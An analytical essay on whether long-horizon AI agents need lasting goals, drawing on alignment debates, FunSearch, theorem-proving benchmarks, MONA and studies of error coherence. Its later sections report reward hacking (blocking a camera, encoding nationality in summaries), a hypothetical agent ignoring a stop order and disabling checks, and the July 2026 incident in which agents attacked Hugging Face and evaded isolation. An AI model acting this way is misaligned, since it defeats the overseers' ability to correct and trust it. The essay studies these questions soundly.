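Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what happens inside the system. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses much the same definition. According to its online *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances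 change.

Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. Soares thinks a chess program has some of it if it wins however its opponent plays. One commenter objected that the program does nothing if someone overturns the board. Both are right, because the program can overcome any legal move but no other obstacle. A claim that a system wants an outcome should therefore specify which obstacles the system can overcome.

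Soares defended the second premise in an earlier comment, arguing that a complete plan for a complicated job would be far too large. Suppose a biologist has to plan six experiments in advance, and each has ten possible results. She would have to work out what each of a million possible sequences of results would mean for her theories, although only one of them will happen. It is much easier to run one experiment, think about the result and choose the next.

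Soares's argument is compatible with an agent choosing one step at a time. He rules out a script written in advance, but he describes an AI that receives observations as they arrive and gives people only its next action.

### Does every hard task push back?

The first premise applies better to running a company than to designing a machine. One commenter suggested that an AI might design a rocket in a single attempt, just as language models often answer a question without trying anything out. Human engineers would then build a prototype, notice what they had left out of the specification and ask for a new design, so the AI would only answer requests and wouldn't have to deal with the obstacles itself.

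The commenter expected Yudkowsky to reply that engineers invent designs by trying ideas, seeing them fail and changing course, and that this takes the same skill as handling surprises in the world. Another participant made a similar point about an AI that only gives advice. To design a working fusion plant, it would have to foresee obstacles at least as well as an agent does, because it couldn't wait to see what went wrong.

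If that's right, an AI could search extensively without wanting anything in Soares's sense, since it would meet all the obstacles in its own calculations. Whether a system counts as wanting an outcome then depends partly on how people have connected it to the world, so behaviourist wanting is a poor test of whether a system is searching.

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, questioned one of Soares's examples of a hard task, writing a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. He pointed out that a writer can decide what will happen, write it down, and then add hints while telling the story. It isn't obvious which of these steps would require an AI to want anything. But the writer's note is a plan that describes how the story ends, so this method still uses a represented end goal.

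### Could learned habits be enough?

The second premise is less convincing if habits can be general, and Chapman's Blockhead showed that they can be more than specific responses to specific situations. For example, "Read the error message, find the line it mentions and correct it" works for many errors that no programmer has seen before.

In 2021, Yudkowsky left room for a very hard problem to be solved without a general search. He described GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and contrasted these with the deeper patterns that let people apply the same thinking to stone tools, other people and mathematics. But he said his view did not rule out a "shallow mind" proving the ABC conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. It would memorise a huge number of patterns from proofs and search very deeply, without understanding mathematics as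 well as people do. Its search would be through proofs, and it might be useless at running a company.

Ngo went further. He thought an AI that had learned only to prove theorems could become much better than people at proving them without having any goals about the world. He argued that people are more agentic than an equally intelligent AI would need to be, because humans evolved while struggling to survive and each generation has to relearn what its parents knew.

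Yudkowsky accepted both facts about humans, but replied that Ngo was probably underestimating how much different skills have in common. A system that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, even without training on them. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never had much success explaining what proving theorems has in common with pursuing goals in the world. Without that explanation, the comparison with cars is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how much any two skills overlap.

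He also suspected that making models like GPT-3 larger would not by itself produce true general intelligence. Later progress doesn't settle whether he was right, because developers also trained the newer models by reinforcement learning, which may have taught them deeper patterns.

### Which part of the system does the re-aiming?

Even if a long task requires repeatedly re-aiming at a goal, a person or a program may do this instead of the language model, by asking the model at each step which action would best achieve the goal. One commenter imagined an AI with a six-month objective and a human reviewer who rates each hour of its work by how well it seems to serve that objective. The AI might learn to do whatever the reviewer will like, without caring what happens in six months. Companies may work this way, since they complete long projects with employees who often just want to satisfy their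 managers.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, takes the idea further. Once agents can do tasks of a certain length, perhaps eight hours, a coordinating program should be able to divide a project of any length into tasks of that size. Suppose a 40-hour project consists of five such tasks, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each one. The agent will complete all five at the first attempt only about 3% of the time. But if the coordinator can recognise a failed task and restart it, the five tasks will take a total of ten attempts on average. This works only if the coordinator can divide the project well, recognise when a part has failed and change the division when a part proves impossible. The planning agents had these duties in Cursor's browser project.

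One reply is to consider the whole system. A language model with no lasting aim can be part of a program that keeps prompting it for the next step towards X, so the program will return to X after every obstacle. This defends the third premise, but we can no longer infer anything about the model from it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, likewise expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolds that prompt a model to plan, criticise, execute and summarise.

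Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought this arrangement made the agents of 2023 less worrying, because people had written the prompts and could read the intermediate goals. He said this reassurance would no longer hold if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning instead of human engineering or imitation of people. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to improve models' coding and mathematical abilities, so the agents of 2023 are a weaker guide to today's.

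### Is answering a question about X the same as wanting X?

Christiano also objected to the fourth premise. An AI may be very good at telling people which action would produce the most X. To find out whether it wants X, we can ask it which action would produce the most Y. If it answers equally well, it may just be good at predicting the effects of actions. For instance, an agent migrating code to a new library might install the library with great persistence, then remove it just as persistently when the user asks.

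Daniel Kokotajlo, whose views are close to Soares's, replied that an AI that wants whatever its prompt requests still wants something. He considered whether people can see and control what it wants a separate question. Christiano answered that nobody doubted language-model agents could work around obstacles, since they already did so in 2023. He said people who claimed these models lacked wants meant that the models had no preferences that stayed coherent over time. He thought that switching between these two meanings of "want" made the argument persuasive.

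Christiano seems right about this. Soares calls his own point almost tautological, and we can't learn from a near-tautology whether a new agent will have stable preferences. Christiano did expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. A system that earns high reward in many kinds of situations may come to want reward, or something that usually accompanies it. That tendency would grow with general competence, not specifically with the length of tasks.

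Turner asked for predictions that would separate the two sides. He predicted that AIs would do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without being generally goal-directed across situations. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 an AI could write novels that beat a random novel from an American bookshop at least half the time in blind judging. If an AI could do this, he was 85% confident that one about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could.

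The second figure matters more for this dispute, but Turner didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept. One commenter replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about this definition, and that nobody knew enough yet to supply it. Turner suggested asking a random group of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. Without such a measure, even a very good novel by an AI would not help resolve the dispute.

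Another commenter predicted that AIs wouldn't reliably trade on their own behalf until they clearly wanted things. But an AI has to prefer some things to others before it can trade for itself, so it's hard to see how this prediction could fail.

### A target that nobody chose

Soares also claims that an AI may need to pursue some target to do well at long tasks, but that this need not be the target it was trained on. He says he offers even less argument for this claim. For example, aliens watching early humans might have thought that people wanted to pass on as many of their genes as possible. The invention of birth control showed that people had wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which had once led to more descendants. The book devotes Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", to this claim.

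Soares's first claim could be true and the second false, since an agent might persistently pursue exactly what its user asked for. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the opposite possibility, in which training produces a mix of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards. The premises about obstacles don't make either outcome more likely, because an agent can be equally persistent in both.

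The book illustrates its view with a fictional AI called Sable. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that training gave Sable tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill, to probe the boundaries of every problem and never to waste a scarce resource. These tendencies would persist from one task to the next. But they describe how Sable works rather than a finished state, so an AI could have all of them without a represented end goal.

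The book also describes how OpenAI's o1 hacked a computer system after being prompted to do so, according to cipher's blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*. In the test, which OpenAI described in 2024, the server o1 had to break into had failed to start. The model found a weakness in the software that managed the test machines and used it to start a new copy of the server, which printed the secret file. This is a good example of getting round an unplanned obstacle, but the target came from the prompt, so the episode doesn't show that o1 had a lasting goal.

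On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, the host asked Soares why people shouldn't take comfort from how helpful ChatGPT and Claude seem. Soares began his answer with the comparison to human evolution. On that view, helpful behaviour doesn't reveal what an AI is aiming at, because many different targets could have produced it in training. If this is correct, ordinary observation of current agents can do little to confirm or refute the second claim.

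### What the premises support

People have drawn at least three conclusions from arguments of this kind. In the migration, they would look like this:

| Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent re-aims within a task | The new library won't install, so the agent finds another way to complete the migration |
| The agent has a goal that lasts across tasks | On its next job, which has nothing to do with the library, the agent still tries to spread its use |
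| The agent has a general search procedure | The agent predicts and compares outcomes in the same way whether it is editing code, scheduling work or persuading a colleague |

The premises support the claim that an agent needs to re-aim within a task, at least where unforeseen obstacles are common. The mud wasp and the fixed rule for the Tower of Hanoi can't re-aim, and both fail when someone interferes. However, re-aiming doesn't always require a represented end goal. A device with the maze table reaches the exit even if someone keeps moving it to other squares. In Soares's sense it wants the exit a little, although nothing in it describes the exit. An agent probably needs such a description to handle obstacles its training didn't cover, but the user's request may serve as that description.

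Re-aiming during a task doesn't imply a goal that lasts across tasks, because the re-aiming can stop when the task does. One commenter compared many human goals to an apple-pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without trying to preserve itself. Another replied that the owner still wants money or status, and that those goals do last. That may be true of people, but we would need evidence about how training shapes an AI before assuming it has equivalent lasting goals. An AI might also have several wants at once. Steven Byrnes, reviewing Soares's post, noted that an AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, with integrity prevailing when the two conflict.

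Coherence theorems might seem to supply the missing step. They concern *utility functions*, which assign a number to each possible outcome, and Ngo raised the question of what Yudkowsky meant by these in Ngo and Yudkowsky's second conversation. The theorems state that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that this does not imply goal-directedness. For any agent at all, we can define a utility function over complete histories h:

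u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the agent would take, and 0 otherwise

A robot that only twitches maximises this function perfectly. We can conclude that an agent is steering the world towards some state only if we assume that its utility depends on states of the world, which is close to what the argument was supposed to prove. Behaviourist wanting avoids this problem only if we name the outcome before we watch the agent, because afterwards we could describe anything it did as what it wanted.

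The premises also don't show that an agent needs a general search procedure. It might get past its obstacles with general habits, or search in one field and not in others. Shah (2022), summarising Yudkowsky's side of the 2021 conversation, gives a further reason to expect search. On this account, plans that could change the world are "consequentialist" because that is the simplest way to produce them, so developers will arrive at it first.

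This is a claim about what training tends to find, and training doesn't always find the simple solution, as the path-star graphs showed. Training on outcomes may favour search more strongly, as it apparently did for the Sokoban agent, but that agent played only one game. To show that an agent has a general search procedure, researchers would have to find a mechanism that predicts and compares outcomes, alter it, and see the agent's choices change accordingly in several unrelated kinds of work.

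## Can discoveries be made without foresight?

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument concerns problems that require something new, so discoveries test it better than routine work. The oldest case is natural selection, which has produced eyes, wings and brains without predicting anything. Offspring differ from their parents at random, and traits that aid reproduction become more common. Selection is myopic because it can't favour a trait for what might evolve from it later.

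Natural selection makes up for its lack of foresight with an enormous number of trials, but those help only if the intermediate forms survive. Suppose a trait requires two mutations, each of which occurs in one birth in a million, and a species has a million births per generation. If the first mutation alone is useful, it can spread through the population, and the second then occurs about once per generation. If the first mutation alone is fatal, both have to occur in the same birth, which happens about once in a million generations.

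Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* since 1988. Their flasks contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to do so after about 31,500 generations. When the researchers restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population, the ability appeared again only in samples from about generation 20,000 onwards. Earlier mutations had evidently made it easier to evolve, although selection couldn't have favoured them for that reason.

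### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Programmers who imitate evolution on a computer can choose what to reward, and rewarding progress towards the goal can backfire. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. One version favoured networks whose robots finished closest to the exit. The harder maze was deceptive, because some dead ends lay near the exit while the real route first led away from it. Networks that steered the robot into those dead ends scored better than networks that got it partway along the real route, so their descendants took over the population.

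The other version, *novelty search*, favoured robots that finished where few had finished before. It scored a finishing point x by its average difference from the k nearest finishing points on record, μ₁ to μₖ:

novelty(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

If three robots have finished 2, 3 and 4 units from x, the average distance is 3. A robot that finishes in an empty corridor, 20, 25 and 30 units from its nearest neighbours, averages 25. It is much more likely to have descendants, even if it finishes further from the exit. (Lehman and Stanley squared the distances, which doesn't change the order here.)

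The number of runs that produced a successful robot was:

| Basis of selection | Easier maze | Harder maze | Harder maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

In the harder maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that measures of progress become less informative as goals become more ambitious.

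The last column shows the main weakness of novelty search. Without the outer walls, a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering off into empty space, without learning anything about the maze. A complicated description of behaviour was less of a problem. Novelty search still solved the enclosed maze about as quickly when Lehman and Stanley compared robots by 200 points along their paths instead of one. The walls made it hard to do something new without learning to navigate. Programming has few such constraints, since an agent can write endless new but useless programs.

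The researchers also had to decide what counted as different. When they compared robots only by distance from the exit, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different parts of the maze could count as the same. The exit played no part in selection, but the robots still had sensors that showed its direction, and the program checked whether each robot had reached it.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

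Google DeepMind's FunSearch replaces random mutations with suggestions from a language model. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe a loop:

1. The system picks two pieces of code from its collection, favouring those with high scores.
2. A language model reads them and writes a new version.
3. An evaluator, which the researchers have written, runs the new code and scores the result.
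4. If the code works, the system adds it to the collection and repeats the process.

FunSearch keeps several separate collections of programs so that one mediocre idea can't spread to all of them. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the collections and restarts each with a good program from one of the remaining collections.

The researchers tried FunSearch on the cap set problem, which concerns lists of digits of a fixed length, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With two digits, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 22 would break the rule, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 3 in both positions. With eight digits there are 6,561 lists, and the largest cap set that mathematicians had found contained 496 of them. FunSearch found one with 512. The researchers drew roughly a million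 samples from the language model, and only four of 140 runs reached 512.

FunSearch evolved a formula that gives each list a priority, and a greedy program chose the 512 lists by repeatedly adding the highest-priority list that was still allowed. The greedy program never looks ahead, so the formula has to supply the long-run information, as a value function would.

The same thing happened when FunSearch evolved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. A common rule, "best fit", puts each item into the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch's rule does this only if the item will fill the bin almost completely, and otherwise puts the item where more space will be left. This avoids small gaps that later items are unlikely to fit. With 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. No part of the search had to predict the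 later items, because rules that left awkward gaps scored worse.

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can rewrite hundreds of lines of code and needs thousands of samples, where FunSearch needed millions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most and improved on several.

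### Where the goal and the foresight are

These systems search by trial, which means they make candidates, measure how good each one is and keep the better ones. An agent that searches by foresight predicts results to decide which candidate to try. Both methods can find an x with a high score(result(x)), so a problem can fit Yudkowsky's formula without requiring any prediction. The two can overlap, since an engineer who tests a bridge design in a simulator is both trying the design and predicting how the bridge will behave. Scoring a cap set requires no such prediction, because counting its members gives the result itself.

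In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the goal is in the evaluator. It determines which of two candidates is better, but doesn't describe the finished object, which nobody had seen. Much of the foresight comes from the people who write the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), expert users of AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions.

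Georgiev and colleagues give an example from a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another. Scoring an arrangement by the distances between cylinders worked better than counting how many touched, because the score could improve before any more cylinders touched. Badly designed evaluators also had loopholes, which AlphaEvolve exploited instead of solving the problem. Describing the target could help too. On one geometry problem, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions as soon as the researchers told it what size was possible.

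They concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody has had time to try, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Research without a cheap evaluator

In most research, no program can score an idea in minutes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6.

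They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the colleagues the researchers had surveyed beforehand. But the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for about 42 hours and stopped after five. Each agent spent less than half of its budget for model calls.

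The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer for evaluation. It never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This resembles what the robots did in the deceptive maze, since each caveat makes a draft slightly more defensible, while starting again with a better method would make it worse for a day or two. However, the experiment can't show that short-sightedness was the cause. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had become fixated on an idea.

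The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The AI reviewer might also have rejected good papers, so it is unclear whether it could have guided a better search. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, had similar problems.

### Proving open conjectures

Mathematical proofs are between these two cases, because a computer can check a finished proof but can't easily score a half-finished one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope for this reason. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested agents on 68 open conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An agent had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it helps complete the proof.

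Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, including the first two successes, the results were:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
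| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

All ten of Astra's attempts at two conjectures succeeded, and 172 attempts at 56 others failed. If it had relied mainly on lucky guesses, we would expect its successes to be more widely scattered. Repeated attempts helped with the last three solved conjectures, but the model's ability within a single attempt seems to have mattered more. Its four proofs of No. 126 appear to contain three different arguments, so it wasn't just repeating one memorised proof.

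The proof of No. 548 shows what a model has to find. No. 548 is the conjecture that a network of n points joined by more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree (a connected network without loops) with k points, provided that n is at least k. For k = 3, this means that if there are more than n/2 links, two of them must share a point.

Astra's proof considers every possible ordering of the points, and counts how often the first point in an ordering has a link to a later one. With m links, the total is exactly 2m(n − 1)!. A separate argument shows that if some tree with k points is missing from the network, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Therefore

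2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

A network with more links than that must contain the tree. Counting orderings brings no visible progress until the two results are combined at the end, so a prover that scored each step by its immediate benefit would have little reason to start this way. But we can't tell from the finished proof whether Astra foresaw the benefit, recognised a familiar kind of counting argument or tried many ideas until one worked. The transcripts of its attempts would be better evidence.

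Other AI proofs have used unexpected methods. Quanta Magazine describes one that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. In September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) had criticized AI companies for disclosing little about how they obtained such results. Without a count of the failed attempts, we can't tell how much trial and error the newer proofs required.

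The evidence does not show that Astra succeeded where Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed because it had a proof checker. GPT-5.6 Sol also had the checker and failed, and nobody has given Astra the two research questions. Adamczewski and Bloom add that their benchmark tests whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can find ones worth solving.

### What can replace foresight?

Suppose a discovery requires ten correct decisions in a row, and each offers ten options. The number of trials needed depends heavily on what feedback is available:

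| Available help | Most trials needed |
|---|---|
| A reliable check after every decision | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Only a check at the end | 10¹⁰ = 10 billion |
| Only a check at the end, but good judgement rules out eight options each time | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |

FunSearch comes closest to the first row, because its evaluator can reward small improvements. So does natural selection when each intermediate form is useful. A model proving a theorem has only the final check to show that its approach works, so it must either look ahead or use the judgement in the third row. That judgement may come from amortised planning, if the model learned it from earlier proofs.

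All these figures assume that a wrong choice uses up only one trial. Software agents can often restore an earlier version, and a species can lose most of its members and still continue. A company that tries a new payment system on all its customers may not get a second attempt. Agents also run out of trials when each one takes months, as in drug testing, and evaluators fail when nobody can tell a promising half-finished idea from a bad one. Soares's premises are most convincing for work with all these difficulties, because foresight must then come from what the agent has already learned, from the people directing it or from lookahead.

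## What does the answer change about the risk of losing control?

Some people find it reassuring that an agent may be able to finish long tasks without a lasting goal. They reason that an agent resists correction only when being stopped would keep it from getting something it wants. If agents can work for days without wanting anything beyond the job, capable agents need not resist correction.

This is sound as a claim about what is possible, since the device with the maze table does nothing to prevent someone from switching it off. But the agents that developers build may be less passive, and an agent can resist without having a lasting goal. If the company tells the migrating agent to stop after 200 of the 300 files, the agent may treat that instruction as an obstacle to finishing the migration and carry on, even though its goal came from the user's request and would have ended with the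 job.

### Leaving the foresight to an overseer

Some researchers have looked for designs that would make the reassuring conclusion true. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. Before each action, such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each option after considering it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating. The agent chooses one step at a time, but it can still take actions that pay off much later, because the overseer can rate those actions highly.

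An agent of this kind should accept correction as long as its overseer would disapprove of resistance. Christiano also expected its failures to be mild. If the overseer rated actions carelessly, the agent would probably do careless work, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal might hide the problem from its users. The disadvantage is that the agent takes only actions that look good to both it and its overseer. In chess, it would play the move its overseer thought best, even if it knew a better one.

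*Paul’s research agenda FAQ* considers the objection that such an agent would learn only to appear obedient. It proposes training the agent to explain its actions in as much detail as anyone asks, and thoroughly examining a random selection of the explanations. This helps only if the overseer can recognise a misleading explanation.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training rule. They wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its developers wouldn't want, through several steps that work only in combination. The two rules train the agent to choose the action with the highest total:

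- Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. It must not depend on what happens afterwards.

In the simplest test, an agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. If the honest solution takes 10 steps and the cheat takes 25, the totals are 0.90 and 1.75, so ordinary training favours the cheat. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, and the overseer sees no reason to approve of it. In the experiment, the MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents trained to consider rewards further ahead learned to block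 the camera.

The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its code then passed those tests but did badly on the researchers' hidden ones. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones.

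In the remaining test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

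The cheating returned when the researchers based approval on outcomes. They had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The agent then learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decisions. An overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems sensible before seeing whether it works.

This requirement limits what the agent can learn. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move that experts first took for a blunder, and MONA would have had difficulty teaching an agent to play it. In the code migration, if the overseer didn't see why breaking sixty tests would save work later, they would reject the rewrite of the shared module, and the agent would learn to patch files at the edge instead. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, because developers can still detect most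 cheating in other ways. They did not measure how much MONA reduces performance on realistic work, and their language-model tests had only two steps each, so its performance over several hundred steps is unknown.

An agent trained with MONA can still cheat within a single step, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. It also has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action.

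### Do longer tasks produce a steady wrong goal?

The reassuring view would gain support if agents that failed at long tasks failed erratically, because an agent that steadily pursued a wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split the error into *bias*, the error in the model's average result, and *variance*, the scatter around that average:

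error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose a coding task has one test, which counts as 1 if the agent's code passes and 0 if it fails. The error is then the average squared distance from 1:

| Runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

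Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same task. The longer half of these attempts was more incoherent than the shorter half, but succeeded about as often.

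The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, and the trend there was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number, but an agent can seldom average over actions it can't undo. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

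*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. In the table, for example, the agent that nearly always succeeds gets the higher score. The post also argues that the evidence on model size is mixed at best, and that a small model may fail consistently because it lacks the ability to succeed, not because it has a wrong goal. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* adds that something unrelated to the models could also explain some of the results.

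In the discussion below the first post, one co-author of the paper agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. Another, Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team has since revised. He defended the finding about task length as extremely robust and argued that a wrong goal is less dangerous if it varies between copies of a model and over time.

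The finding about length seems solid for these tasks, but variation between attempts doesn't show that an agent lacks a goal within each attempt. Suppose an agent does the migration 30 times. In some runs it deletes the failing tests, in others it edits the program that reports them, and in the rest it works honestly. Its results vary widely, but it may still pursue its aim persistently for hours in every run. The researchers did not study whether errors within one attempt are consistent.

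Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks for which they believed the training goal was not badly wrong. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias will dominate as models become more capable, because a better model will more reliably do what its training rewarded.

### How harm can come from local steps

An agent that chooses one step at a time can do harm without any aim of its own. A language model learns from text in which people conceal mistakes, cheat on exams and go along with a group. If the record of its work starts to resemble such a story, the most plausible next action may be one that continues the story. A short-sighted training rule doesn't remove these habits. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may cheat over many steps because cheating suits the character its developers gave it, even if that training never rewarded cheating.

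Training on outcomes can also teach an agent to get past safeguards. Suppose 5 of 100 attempts at a task succeed, 4 of them because the agent switched off a check. Reinforcement learning then makes the agent more likely to switch off checks, whatever the developers intended the check to do. The agent can later switch off checks out of habit, without predicting anything.

An agent may also persist because its scaffold keeps prompting it, even if the model would have stopped on its own. Agents can keep one another working too, by passing on tasks and notes.

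### What motivated the agents in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the reasoning in about 1,300 records of the agents' work.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are like this. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and hoped the attack would help. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave information about the scoring program or access to it as a reason, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 were following another agent's assignment, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An AI system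 classified these reasons, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its work carefully.

The main motive therefore came from the task in the prompt. The agents also looked ahead in their reasoning. They expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify them for cheating, and they worked hard to defeat this check, which did not exist. One agent abandoned an experiment after estimating that it had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of making the agent fail.

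Other motives spread from agent to agent. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found a way to leave each other messages. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. That coordinator had taken over research from another agent, which had much less of its budget left. The project could therefore outlast the agents working on it, even if none of them had a lasting goal.

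Some agents gave up their remaining chance of passing to gather information for the group. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this. According to one researcher, the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases, which may explain why they accepted such requests.

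Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one reasoned. A few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a colleague's proposal to email a stranger. The colleague accepted the correction and dropped the proposal, but the attack continued, and expressing ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

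### What an evaluator can infer

An evaluator who knows only that an agent has a long time horizon can infer that it avoids or repairs enough mistakes to finish long tasks under the test's scaffold and conditions, and that it could probably do a lot of damage if someone misdirected it. Soares's argument implies that the agent also wants the outcome in a behaviourist sense, at least until the task ends. But the evaluator can't infer that the agent has a goal that lasts across tasks, or that it would treat a person who tried to stop it as another obstacle.

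A short horizon isn't reassuring by itself either, because tests of single agents don't measure what agents can do together. Wijk and colleagues think that the July agents together achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

To look for a lasting goal, evaluators could interrupt an agent in different situations:

| When the company stops the agent | What resistance would suggest |
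|---|---|
| Halfway through the migration | It treats the order as an obstacle to the task |
| Halfway through, with another agent ready to finish | It wants something besides a finished migration |
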